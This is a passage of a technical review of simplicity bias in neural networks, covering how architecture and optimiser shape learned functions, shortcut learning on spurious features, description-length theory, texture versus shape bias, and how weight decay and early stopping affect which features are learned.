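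Almost all the random ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activation functions, complexity rose sharply with both depth and weight size. The difference comes from the shapes of the activation functions. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's weights and bias by ten multiplies its output by ten without changing its shape. The same change turns the gentle slope of a tanh neuron into something close to a step.

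Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low even in deep networks. Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard range, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention does, raised complexity. Width had no effect on complexity. Extra neurons can increase what a network is able to learn without changing what a random draw usually looks like, so this result is compatible with the finding of Fridovich-Keil and colleagues that wider networks learn fast waves more readily.

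The researchers also built a network without this bias. Its weights directly set the strength of each sine wave in its output, so random weights gave equal importance to all frequencies. Gradient descent could train this network, but the result was practically useless on new data. Gradient descent alone therefore does not make every architecture generalise.

Gradient descent does not seem to be necessary for good generalisation. In earlier work, Chiang and colleagues drew random weights and kept the networks that fitted the training data. These generalised about as often as networks trained by gradient descent. *Neural Redshift* attributes this to the architecture, because the result disappeared when the unbiased network replaced the ordinary one. *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning* likewise uses a worked example to argue that the optimiser affects training but is not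 the main cause of simplicity.

There is also evidence that gradient descent contributes. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) offer a theory of why networks often learn in stages, with long plateaus between improvements. On a plateau, the weights are near a saddle, a point where the loss is almost flat but still falls in some directions. At each stage, the network computes a function that a smaller network could compute, and later stages require more hidden units. The theory covers fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks. According to the theory, the stages can arise from the data, in which case training produces low-rank weights (which combine only a few independent patterns), or from the initial weights, in which case it produces sparse weights (most of which are close to zero).

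Language models show a similar progression. *A Distributional Simplicity Bias in the Learning Dynamics of Transformers* reports that transformers trained on natural language learn interactions among a few words before interactions among many.

Random-weight experiments don't involve an optimiser, so they can show that an architecture is enough to produce simple functions, but not what gradient descent adds, because trained weights are not random draws. Studies of training show how a network changes as it learns, but both the architecture and the optimiser affect those changes. Separating their effects requires changing one while keeping the other fixed.

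*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with a simplified version of Muon, an optimiser that evens out the size of updates across directions. In deep linear networks, gradient descent strengthens one principal direction of the data at a time, and in a simplified form of attention it develops one attention head at a time. Neither pattern appears with the simplified Muon. The architecture is the same, so this step-by-step growth must depend on the optimiser.

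The experiments with tanh keep the optimiser fixed, but changing the scale of the random weights alters both the prior and the starting point of training, which might have separate effects. To test this, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues started gradient descent from a complex function in an architecture that favours simple ones. Training did not end at a complex solution, so the architecture's preference outweighed the starting point in this case.

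The architecture best explains why networks with far more weights than training examples generalise at all, which is the only question Mingard and colleagues try to answer. They expect the optimiser to matter more for differences between networks that already generalise, and suggest that much of the recent progress of large models comes from biases that training adds.

### Tasks that need complex functions

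The no-free-lunch theorem limits what any preference can achieve. Every learner does equally well on inputs outside its training set when performance is averaged over all possible target functions, with equal weight on each. For example, seven binary digits give 128 possible inputs, so 2^64 functions agree with a given set of 64 training labels. For any unseen input, exactly half of these functions return 1 and half return 0. If they are all equally likely, no method can predict the unseen label better than chance.

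This average has little to do with the problems people want to solve. Fewer than 2^100 of the 2^128 functions, or less than one in 268 million, have a program shorter than 100 bits. Almost all the others have hardly any pattern to learn. The theorem implies that a network's success depends on how well its bias matches its tasks. This is compatible with some learners being better than others on real tasks, and with one architecture serving many tasks. How many tasks a single bias can serve is an empirical question.

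In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for the best activation function for each of more than 20 datasets. They defined each function by its values at about 50 points, joined by straight lines, so it could take the shape of a ReLU, a wave or something irregular. An inner loop trained the network's weights with the activation function fixed, and an outer loop then adjusted the function to lower the error on held-out data. Each round of the outer loop used new initial weights and a new split of the data, so that the function would also work in later training runs.

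On four standard image classification datasets, the learned activation functions were barely better than ReLU. A search that started from ReLU ended close to GeLU, a widely used smooth variant. A search that started from a flat line ended at a wave-like function that did about as well. ReLU is therefore close to one good solution for these datasets, but there is at least one other. The test used plain three-layer networks, so the result is weak evidence about which activation function is best for a modern image model.

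The researchers then turned the same datasets into regression tasks, in which the network had to return the class as a number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven. Accuracy fell, and the learned activation functions now gave a clear improvement. More complex functions were also more accurate in regression, but not in classification. This may be because a regression output must jump sharply between similar-looking digits. A badly written 1 can resemble a 7, but any value between 1 and 7 is wrong for both.

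Tabular data often requires such jumps too, since a change in the day of the week can completely change the right answer. On 16 tabular datasets, plain networks usually did worse than boosted decision trees, a method that combines many small sets of yes-or-no rules. Learned activation functions closed the gap, and giving each column its own learned function sometimes made the networks better than the trees. But the best level of complexity varied between datasets, and ReLU networks already did well on those where it was low.

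Arithmetic with repeating patterns is also difficult. In *Neural Redshift*, networks had to classify lists of whole numbers by the remainder of their sum after division by 10, 7 or 4. Smaller divisors make the answer alternate faster. ReLU networks could fit the training examples in every version, but they generalised only when the divisor was 10. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions after the researchers tuned the scale of the neurons' inputs.

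In grokking, a network fits its training examples long before it generalises to new ones. Teney, Jiang and colleagues found that learned activation functions can also eliminate this delay on algorithmic tasks, so it may come from a mismatch between the task and the architecture's bias.

Complexity does not explain all of these results, because a network can favour functions of the right complexity that are still wrong for the task. On photographs of house numbers, networks with ReLU and with learned activation functions reached different accuracies at the same measured complexity. In the remainder task, some activation functions failed at every scale.

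### Transformers

Transformers seem to have a particularly strong preference for simple functions. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) found that transformers with random weights are more biased towards low-sensitivity functions than recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time.

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared small transformers with multilayer perceptrons, plain networks in which each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. The task was k-parity, in which the label depends on whether a fixed set of about half of the input's d binary digits contains an odd number of ones. The network has to work out which digits are in the set. More digits make the task harder, and a noisy version gives some examples the wrong label.

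Both architectures reliably learned the 16-digit version of the task from 8,000 noise-free examples, about an eighth of the 65,536 possible inputs. Memorising the examples would have fitted the training data equally well, so simplicity bias helped here, even though parity is far from smooth.

The architectures differed when the number of examples increased to 80,000. The perceptrons solved the 22-digit task, but the transformers did worse than before if the number of training steps stayed the same. With 18 digits, they classified only 51 per cent of their training examples correctly. When the number of steps increased in proportion to the data, they solved the 18-digit task perfectly. The same architecture could therefore represent the answer, and slow training had caused the failure.

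Transformers coped better with wrong labels, which the perceptrons tended to memorise, but worse with long inputs, especially when data were plentiful. Paren attributes this difference to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers. But the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting. They also used weight decay and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, while the perceptrons used neither. Both techniques discourage memorisation, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the architecture.

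A further experiment combined five easy features, each matching the label 60 per cent of the time, with one harder feature that always matched it. With 8,000 examples, both architectures reached about 99.9 per cent accuracy on the training data. Yet they struggled to use the perfect feature once it had at least ten digits, or at least 14 if the easy features had only two digits each. Training on fresh examples at every step helped the perceptrons but often made the transformers worse.

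In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced two non-linear parts of the transformer, the activation function and the softmax in attention, with learned curves. On algorithmic tasks, the new designs learned faster and generalised better, but the gains seldom carried over to other tasks. A design optimised for memorising number pairs scored 43 percentage points above the standard transformer on that task after a fixed number of steps, but 15 points below it on copying sequences. Gains on text and computer code were small but carried over better. The standard design therefore looks like a reasonable compromise for language but a poor choice for many narrow algorithms.

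Pari, Duggal and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity Bias in Attention*, tried to avoid choosing between such biases. Attention combines pieces of information using a relevance score for each. Linear attention uses the scores directly as weights, while softmax attention exponentiates them and rescales the results to add up to one. If two pieces have scores of 5 and 4, linear attention weights them in the ratio 5 to 4, but softmax weights them about 2.7 to 1. Doubling both scores leaves the linear ratio unchanged and raises the softmax ratio to about 7.4 to 1. Softmax can therefore pick out a single item, and it did better at looking up information, while linear attention did better at regression from examples in the input.

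Pari and colleagues replaced softmax and linear attention with a learnable polynomial that can represent linear attention exactly and softmax approximately. When the polynomial started as linear attention, it came close on each task to whichever of the two did better. On regression, it did better starting from linear attention than from an approximation of softmax, although it could represent the same functions in both cases. So the starting point can matter, despite the result in *Neural Redshift*. One possible reason for the difference is that Pari and colleagues changed the initial shape of the non-linearity itself, which ordinary networks keep fixed throughout training.

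## How the preference for easy features produces shortcuts

A preference for simple functions can produce shortcuts when the training data contain an easy feature, such as a background or a texture, that usually goes with the right label. Networks tend to learn this feature first, and once it predicts most of the labels, little error remains to drive the learning of harder features. Adding training data can make the learned rule more or less reliable.

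### Digits joined to photographs

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built a dataset in which every image contains two features that each predict the label. They joined a handwritten digit from MNIST to a photograph from CIFAR-10, one above the other. Every image in one class combined a zero with a car, and every image in the other combined a one with a truck. Telling a zero from a one is much easier than telling a car from a truck, but GoogLeNet, a standard convolutional network, still reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

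The researchers trained GoogLeNet and three other convolutional networks on 50,000 of the joined images, and all four classified new ones almost perfectly. To find out which half a network relied on, they shuffled one half across the test images so that it was unrelated to the label. They then measured how well the network's scores separated the two classes, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and about 0.5 for random scores on this dataset. The area fell to between 0.50 and 0.52 when they shuffled the digits, but stayed at 1.00 when they shuffled the photographs.

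The networks relied almost entirely on the digits. Their scores hardly changed when the photographs were wrong, so they were as confident about a zero joined to a truck as about a zero joined to a car. The result was the same with other pairs of digits and other classes of photograph.

Shah and colleagues also made synthetic datasets, in which they could define simplicity exactly. In a linear feature, a single threshold separates the two classes, while in a banded feature the classes alternate along a line. They measured a feature's complexity by how many linear pieces a classifier's boundary needs to separate the classes perfectly, which is four for five bands and six for seven. When they gave a network one linear feature and 249 banded ones, all perfectly predictive, it used only the linear feature.

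"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" proves that a network with one hidden layer relies on the linear feature when trained on data with one linear feature and one three-band feature. A small example shows why the linear feature has a head start. Suppose it is +1 in one class and −1 in the other, while the three-band feature is 0 in one class and either +1 or −1, equally often, in the other. At the start of training, every example pushes the weight on the linear feature in the same direction. For the three-band feature, the examples at +1 and −1 push in opposite directions and cancel out. The linear feature soon removes almost all the error, which leaves little signal to strengthen the weight on the three-band feature.

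The preference for simple features can reduce accuracy within the training distribution as well as outside it. In another dataset, the linear feature carried no information about a tenth of the examples, so a rule based on it could be right only 95 per cent of the time, while each of 49 seven-band features predicted every label. Networks trained without the linear feature learned the banded ones and made almost no errors on new examples, but networks trained with it used only that feature and reached about 95 per cent accuracy. The researchers tried 180 combinations of training settings for each network, and even the best did not solve the problem.

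### Attempted remedies

Shah and colleagues tried several remedies, mostly on the synthetic data. Neither dropout nor a penalty on large weights made the networks use the banded features. Changing the optimiser, the activation function or the size of the initial weights made no difference either.

The paper also tested ensembles, which combine the outputs of several independently trained networks and help when those networks make different mistakes. On data with only five-band features, all equally complex, different networks learned different features, and an ensemble of ten improved accuracy by about 20 per cent. But when the data included an easy, noisy feature, every network learned that one and misclassified the same examples, so an ensemble of ten did no better than a single network.

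The researchers also tested only one of these remedies, adversarial training, on the joined images. This method trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it. Before adversarial training, the networks got almost all altered test images wrong. Afterwards they got at least 98 per cent of them right, but they still relied only on the digits.

Changing the starting point helped somewhat. The researchers first trained a network on banded features alone, then added the linear feature and continued training. The network still relied somewhat on the banded features, but much less than before. When they mixed its weights with random ones, and the random weights made up more than half of the mix, the network ended up using only the linear feature.

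Later studies of joined images had mixed results. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) describes a ResNet-18, another standard convolutional network, trained to predict the photograph's class. Its answers on test images matched the digit's label about 99 per cent of the time. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) treats a network's top-ranked components as its most important features, and reports that this approach finds networks that use the photographs. These networks can therefore represent the harder half of the image, but ordinary training tends to produce networks that ignore it.

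### Why the amount of data matters

In the joined images, the easy feature always predicts the correct label, but real shortcuts usually fail on some training examples. The network can then lower its training loss by learning a better feature. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of when it will do so.

Their theory uses the minimum description length principle, which treats learning as data compression. To send the labels of a dataset to someone who already has the images, you would first describe a rule that predicts the labels, then send whatever information the rule leaves out. If the rule gives the right label a probability q, sending that label takes −log₂ q bits. This is 1 bit when the rule can only guess between two classes, about 0.15 bits when q is 90 per cent, and 3.3 bits when q is 10 per cent. A complicated rule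 takes longer to describe but may save bits on every label.

Some of the cost per label is the same for every rule, because no rule can predict the random part of the labels. Leaving this out, the expected cost of a rule p is

L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of excess bits per label compared with the best possible prediction. According to the theory, a network learns the rule with the lowest total.

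Suppose that a network for detecting pneumonia in X-rays could learn one of three rules. A shortcut based on a single mark in the picture costs 100 bits to describe and 0.3 excess bits per example. A reliable rule based on the lungs costs 1,000 bits and 0.05 per example. An environment-specific rule also works out from many small signs which hospital took the picture, and uses what it has learned about that hospital's patients. It costs 10,000 bits to describe but has no excess cost per example. With these invented numbers, the total costs in bits are:

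| Training examples | Shortcut | Reliable rule | Environment-specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 1,050 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 3,100 | 1,500 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 300,100 | 51,000 | 10,000 |

The reliable rule takes 900 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.25 bits per example, so it gives a shorter total description after 900 / 0.25 = 3,600 examples. The environment-specific rule takes another 9,000 bits and saves another 0.05 per example, so it gives a shorter total description than the reliable rule after 9,000 / 0.05 = 180,000 examples. Between 3,600 and 180,000 examples, the network uses the reliable rule. Beyond 180,000, more data makes the network more accurate in the hospitals it was trained on but less dependable in a new one, where the small signs may mean something else or nothing.

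The range in which the network uses the reliable rule depends on the alternatives. If the shortcut were worse, with 0.55 excess bits per example, the first switch would come at 1,800 examples instead of 3,600. If the environment-specific rule took 19,000 bits to describe, the second switch would come at 360,000 examples. The range would disappear if the environment-specific rule took only 1,100 bits. That rule would overtake the shortcut at about 3,330 examples, before the reliable rule could, so the network would switch directly from one unreliable rule to the other.

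Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting training data can act as regularisation. This would be hard to apply, because developers seldom know how hard the competing rules are to learn. If they limited the data too early, the network would keep using the shortcut. Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining on varied data can make complex rules, including reliable ones, easier to learn later.

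### Coloured digits and watermarks

To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was 5 or higher. Every image came from one of two environments. In one, digits labelled 5 or higher were red and the rest green, while the other environment reversed the colours.

In one experiment, three quarters of the images came from the first environment, so a rule based on colour alone was right 75 per cent of the time. A rule based on the digit's shape was always right. The colour rule is easy to learn but only slightly shortens the encoding of the labels, since each label still takes about 0.81 bits. As the theory predicted, networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on shape when they had more.

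Another experiment divided the images equally between the environments, so colour alone predicted nothing. The researchers also changed 15 per cent of the labels, which limited the shape rule to 85 per cent accuracy. The last column of pixels in each image contained a watermark, one of 50 random patterns specific to its environment. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the environment, work out what the colour meant there and predict every label, including the changed ones. Networks relied most on shape at intermediate dataset sizes, then switched to the watermarks when they had enough data. A network that had switched would be unable to interpret the colours in an environment with unfamiliar watermarks.

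To predict the switches, the researchers had to estimate L(p), the number of bits needed to describe each rule. Nobody can compute the shortest possible description, so they used prequential coding, which measures how quickly a network learns. They shuffled every feature except one, trained new networks on larger and larger samples, and measured how many bits each network needed to encode the labels that came next. The estimate of L(p) is the total number of bits for these labels minus the number the final network would have needed for them. For example, if each label takes 1 bit for the first 200 examples and 0.1 bits from then on, the estimate is 200 × (1 − 0.1) = 180 bits.

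The researchers varied how well each feature predicted the label and the number of watermarks. Making colour less predictive led networks to stop using it sooner, and adding watermarks delayed the switch away from shape. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all configurations. The main difference was that the theory predicts a sudden switch, whereas real networks switched gradually and used both features for a while.

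This is good evidence that the trade-off exists, but "simple" here means "quickly learned by this kind of network". The method measures how fast a network learns each feature alone and uses that to predict which one the network will use when both are available. It does not explain why shape takes longer to learn than colour. The tests were also limited to networks with two hidden layers and images 32 pixels wide, because each estimate of learning speed required training many networks from scratch. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that their candidate rules use completely separate features, some of them perfectly predictive. Real tasks usually have many partly predictive features that interact, so a network may blend them and never make a clear switch.

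The formula can also explain why networks ignored the photographs in the joined images. The digits predicted every label, so a network using them needed no extra bits to encode the labels, and no amount of data could have made the photographs worth learning. The networks' reliance on Shah and colleagues' noisy linear feature is harder to explain. That feature gave no information about the labels of a tenth of the 40,000 training examples, so encoding those labels took 1 bit each, or 4,000 bits in total. By the formula, the networks should have switched to a seven-band feature if it took fewer than 4,000 extra bits to describe. Shah and colleagues did not measure how many it took. Either the banded features took too many bits to describe, or gradient descent got stuck on the linear feature even though another rule would have needed fewer bits in total to describe both the rule and the labels.

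### Texture and shape

Image classifiers trained on ordinary photographs can also use different features to predict the same label. A cat's outline and its fur nearly always appear together, so high accuracy does not show which of them a network uses. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) argued that convolutional networks rely more on texture than on overall shape, contrary to a common assumption. Part of the evidence was that models limited to small patches of an image can still classify ImageNet photographs.

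Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* describes how the researchers separated shape from texture. They filled the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People labelled hundreds of these pictures by shape almost every time. Four image classifiers tended to label them by texture, calling the cat an elephant.

Spectral bias is compatible with a preference for texture, because it concerns how quickly a network's output changes with its input, not how quickly brightness changes across an image. A convolutional network can detect texture from small patches, but it has to combine distant parts of the image to recognise an overall shape. This may make texture easier to learn, but the test with conflicting pictures shows only which feature the networks used, not whether it was easier to learn.

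The local features that networks prefer include small pieces of outline as well as texture. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) changed pictures so that they kept their local features but lost their overall shape. People identified only 28 per cent of these correctly, while networks gave them the same labels as the normal versions. Small changes along the contours caused people no difficulty, but the networks could no longer classify the pictures accurately. Baker and colleagues concluded that the networks had access to the relations between neighbouring edges but not to global shape.

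Training can partly change this. Doshi (2025) studied contour integration, the ability to group aligned edges into a longer outline. Standard convolutional networks trained to recognise objects did not integrate contours, but they learned to after further training on the task. As with the joined images, the networks could use the harder feature, but their original training had not led them to do so.

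Newer networks still differ from people. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) also describes networks as more biased towards texture than people are. It points out that most tests of shape use only an object's outer contour, although shading and inner contours also carry information about shape. To study these other cues, it introduces 120,000 pictures of objects with substituted textures, seen from many angles.

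In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and their colleagues published a much broader comparison in the journal iScience. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), a Swiss newspaper report, they tested people and more than 200 networks with many different designs and training methods. They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories in several ways. Some became black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur. In another set, many small copies of objects filled the picture, which preserved the details inside each object but destroyed the overall outline.

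No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all these conditions. The networks consistently did worse than people when the silhouette was the only clue. *Menschen erkennen undeutliche Bilder besser als KI-Modelle*, an article in the German science magazine Spektrum, mentions that AI sometimes mistook the altered pictures for crossword puzzles.

The result is unlikely to depend on one architecture, given the number of networks tested. But people have seen many silhouettes, in shadows and on road signs, while training photographs contain few. Some of the gap between people and networks may therefore come from the scarcity of silhouettes in training rather than a general preference for texture.

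### Rules with exceptions

People also learn rules that are too simple. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, asked 207 people to sort pictures of bugs into "good" and "bad". The bugs differed in their wings, antennae and body pattern, each of which came in two versions, making eight bugs in all. Sorting by a single feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six of them, and the other two were exceptions.

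Participants saw 240 pictures in five blocks and learned after each answer whether they were right. One group saw the same proportion of exceptions in every block. A second group saw no exceptions in the first block and more in each later one, until exceptions made up half of the last block. A third group had the reverse order. Everyone saw each bug the same number of times overall.

The researchers also trained a small network with 32 hidden neurons for each participant, using the same sequence of bugs that the participant saw. They compared each person's and each network's answers with several possible strategies. The table gives the percentage of people and of networks whose answers in the final test best matched the correct strategy, which used both the rule and its exceptions.

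| Order of training | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| More exceptions over time | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| Constant mix | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Fewer exceptions over time | 19.4% | 29.2% |

With the constant mix, people got only 44 per cent of the exceptions right in the first block, which is worse than guessing. One would expect this if many of them were applying the rule to every bug. The networks also did worse than chance on the exceptions for a time. The researchers had chosen the networks' learning rate and internal noise to match human accuracy, which accounts for some of the similarity. But introducing exceptions gradually helped with 34 of the 35 combinations of settings they tried, so that benefit did not depend on their choice.

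These results also show a limit of the description-length theory. All three groups saw the same examples in the same quantities, and L(p) + N × D(p) does not depend on the order of the examples. But the order changed what people and networks learned, so a rule's total description length is not enough to predict whether a learner will find it in a limited number of steps.

Rubruck and colleagues attribute the networks' difficulty to compression. While a network learns the rule, its hidden neurons respond less and less to the other two features. Weak responses produce weak gradients, which make it hard for the network to start using these features later. A growing share of exceptions keeps producing errors that the rule cannot fix, and these errors gradually restore the lost information. In the trained networks, the gradual order pushed the internal representations of the two exceptions further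 apart but did not detectably change how well the networks separated the two classes of rule-following bugs.

The gradual order ended with the most exceptions, so it might have helped because the most recent examples had the greatest effect. The researchers tested this by retraining all the networks with an extra block of the constant mix at the end. The benefit of the gradual order shrank from 6.3 to 4.0 percentage points. The harm from the reverse order disappeared, so in the networks it had come from the lack of exceptions at the end of training.

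If compression is the problem, the gradual order should help most when a learner is already used to ignoring features. A second experiment tested this with 1,027 people and a matching set of networks. Before the main task, half of them learned a rule based on one feature, and the other half learned a rule that combined two features, neither of which was enough on its own. They then did the main task with either the constant mix or the gradual order.

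The gradual order raised the proportion of people who learned both the rule and its exceptions from 41.7 to 78.8 per cent after the one-feature task, and from 51.4 to 73.4 per cent after the two-feature task. In the networks, it improved accuracy on exceptions by 5.1 percentage points after the one-feature task and by 1.8 points after the two-feature task. This difference disappeared when the researchers froze the hidden layer, so that only the output weights could change. The earlier task therefore affected the networks through their hidden features, as the compression explanation requires. The evidence for people is less direct, because the researchers inferred compression from reaction times rather than measuring brain activity.

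Using the gradual order to prevent shortcuts requires knowing in advance which examples are exceptions. In the first experiment, this order also slightly reduced the networks' accuracy on the bugs that followed the rule. Rubruck and colleagues note that this loss of accuracy can cancel the benefit when exceptions are rare enough, and that earlier studies of ordinary deep networks often found little or no benefit from ordering the training data.

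## What weight decay, early stopping and the optimiser change

Developers can change which features a network learns, without changing its data or architecture, by penalising large weights, stopping training early or choosing a different optimiser. The effect of each choice depends on how strong a feature is in the training data, not on whether it is reliable, so each can strengthen or weaken a shortcut. Methods that do reduce reliance on spurious features need additional information or assumptions, such as labels that identify the examples where a shortcut fails, or the assumption that the features a network learns first are the spurious ones.

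### Ridge regression and early stopping

Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Weight decay has much the same effect in a neural network as this penalty has in linear regression. Early stopping adds no penalty, but it also limits how closely a model fits its training data. For linear models, a short calculation shows how similar early stopping is to ridge regression.

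As in the analysis of spectral bias, the calculation splits the target into patterns that gradient descent learns independently, here called modes. A mode's eigenvalue λ is large if the pattern varies strongly across the training inputs. Ridge regression with penalty strength α learns only part of each mode, the fraction

λ / (λ + α)

Gradient descent with step size η leaves (1 − ηλ)ᵗ of the error in a mode after t steps, as in the earlier example with two neighbouring inputs. Stopping at that point therefore gives the fraction

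1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵗ

*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) matched the two methods by setting the penalty to one divided by the training time, which here means α = 1/(ηt). The table applies this rule to modes with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, using a step size of 0.1.

| Penalty α | Steps t | Strong mode, ridge | Strong mode, early stopping | Weak mode, ridge | Weak mode, early stopping |
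|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50% | 65% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 91% | over 99.9% | 9.1% | 9.5% |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 99% | 100% | 50% | 63% |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 99.9% | 100% | 91% | over 99.9% |

Weight decay with a penalty of 0.1 and early stopping after 100 steps both keep most of the strong mode and less than a tenth of the weak one. Early stopping separates the modes more sharply because it is equivalent to a ridge penalty that differs for each mode. After 100 steps, that penalty is about 0.00003 for the strong mode and 0.095 for the weak one.

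Ridge regression is equivalent to averaging over early and late stopping times. *Ridge Regression from Poisson Resetting* (Jolakoski, 2026) considers training that is equally likely to restart from zero at every instant. The average of the weights over time is exactly the ridge solution, although no single run settles there. Because the average includes runs that have only just restarted, ridge shrinks a strong mode by 9 per cent, when 100 uninterrupted steps would learn it almost completely. Restarting at regular intervals produces a different pattern of shrinkage across modes.

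Suppressing weak modes is useful because noise affects them most. If the labels contain random noise with variance σ² and there are n training examples, the noise adds σ²/(nλ) to the squared error of a fully learned coefficient. This is 100 times as much for the weak mode as for the strong one. A ridge penalty of 0.1 cuts the weak mode's noise error from 100σ²/n to about 0.83σ²/n, but it also removes 91 per cent of the true pattern in that mode. The penalty reduces the mode's total squared error only if the square of the true coefficient is less than about 120σ²/n. Both methods therefore help only when weak modes contain little of the true pattern relative to the noise.

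Ali and colleagues prove that early stopping's expected error in estimating the weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression at the matching penalty. If the true weights have no preferred direction and each method has its best setting, the ratio is between 1 and 1.22. Using both methods at once adds little, and *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) proves that early stopping has no further benefit once the ridge penalty is large enough.

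### Small weights favour large features

A strong mode is not necessarily reliable. Suppose a model has to predict y, which is either +1 or −1, from two inputs, x₁ = y and x₂ = 10y. The model's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so any weights with w₁ + 10w₂ = 1 fit perfectly. Among these, w₁ = 1/101 and w₂ = 10/101 have the smallest sum of squares. With these weights, the second input contributes 100/101 of the output, or about 99 per cent.

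If x₂ is spurious and its sign flips in new data, the output becomes (1 − 100)/101, or −0.98 times the right answer, so the model is always wrong. The weights (1, 0) would still give the right answer, but their sum of squares is about 100 times as large. If x₁ were the spurious input instead, the minimum-norm solution would work well, because flipping x₁ would only reduce the output to 0.98 times the right answer.

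A stronger or weaker penalty would not change the 99 per cent. Ridge regression shrinks both weights in proportion here, and gradient descent from zero keeps them in the same ratio wherever it stops. Rescaling x₂ to the same size as x₁ would make their contributions equal. Developers often rescale a network's inputs this way, but the network also computes its own features, and some of those will be larger than others.

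Training data can distinguish between the two inputs if they sometimes disagree. Suppose that x₂ has the wrong sign in a tenth of the training examples. Now only the weights (1, 0) fit every example, so a model without a penalty ignores x₂. With a penalty α on the squared weights, added to the average squared error, the solution changes as follows when the right answer is 1:

| Penalty α | Contribution of x₁ | Usual contribution of x₂ | Output when they agree | Output when x₂ is wrong |
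|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.85 | −0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.07 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

At a penalty of 1, the model gets every exception wrong, although it could have fitted them all. A very large penalty reduces the contribution of x₂ again, but only because the whole output shrinks towards zero.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) proves a general version of this result. The paper measures reliance on a background, for example, by keeping the background of a boat picture, replacing the boat with an unrelated object, and calculating how strongly the model's output still varies with the original label. In linear regression with enough data and no penalty, this reliance is zero on average. It rises as the penalty increases from zero, then falls when the penalty becomes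 very large.

Under certain conditions on the data, the penalty that gives the lowest test loss lies in the range where a higher penalty makes the model rely more on the background. A developer who raises the penalty from zero to this value therefore increases that reliance while lowering test loss. Both can happen because the background also helps to predict the labels of test examples from the same distribution.

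Removing the penalty does not stop large networks from relying on spurious features. When Bombari and Mondelli trained a two-layer network with more weights than it needed to fit the data, it relied on the spurious feature even with almost no penalty. They explain this with a simpler model, in which the first layer is random and fixed and training changes only the second. If this model is wide enough, it makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with a penalty, even when its own penalty is zero. The strength of the regression's penalty depends on the model's activation function.

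They also tested why backgrounds are easy to learn. In CIFAR-10 pictures of boats and trucks, a few patterns account for much of the variation in the background, so these patterns have large eigenvalues. When the researchers evened out the variation across patterns, models relied less on the background. Training therefore favours features that need only small weights, which can include a background because it varies so strongly.

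### Grokking

Sometimes the general rule is the one that needs smaller weights. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. A network trained on some of the possible sums often fits those long before it gets the rest right, which is called grokking. Weight decay seems to be important for this later improvement.

According to the circuit-efficiency explanation, the network can develop two circuits, which are parts of the network that produce answers in different ways. One memorises the training sums, and the other performs modular addition. Memorising needs extra weight for every example, while modular addition needs the same amount however many examples there are. Suppose memorising needs 1 unit of squared weight per example and modular addition needs 500 units in total. With 300 training examples, memorising needs less squared weight,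 but with 1,000, modular addition needs half as much as memorising.

On this explanation, the delay occurs because the network learns the memorising circuit first, and that circuit removes most of the training error. The remaining error changes the weights only slightly, but the penalty continues to shrink them. The network can then lower its total loss by relying more on the general circuit, which incurs a smaller penalty for the same answers, and less on the memorising one. It answers new sums correctly once the general circuit outweighs the memorised responses. If there are too few examples for the general circuit to incur the smaller penalty, the network should keep memorising however long it trains.

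*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports evidence that weight decay simplifies networks as they generalise. It describes grokking in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition and a 12-layer plain network trained on MNIST digits. In both, the error on held-out examples and the effective rank of the weight matrices dropped at the same time. A weight matrix is a sum of independent patterns, each with a strength called a singular value, and the effective rank is low when a few patterns dominate.

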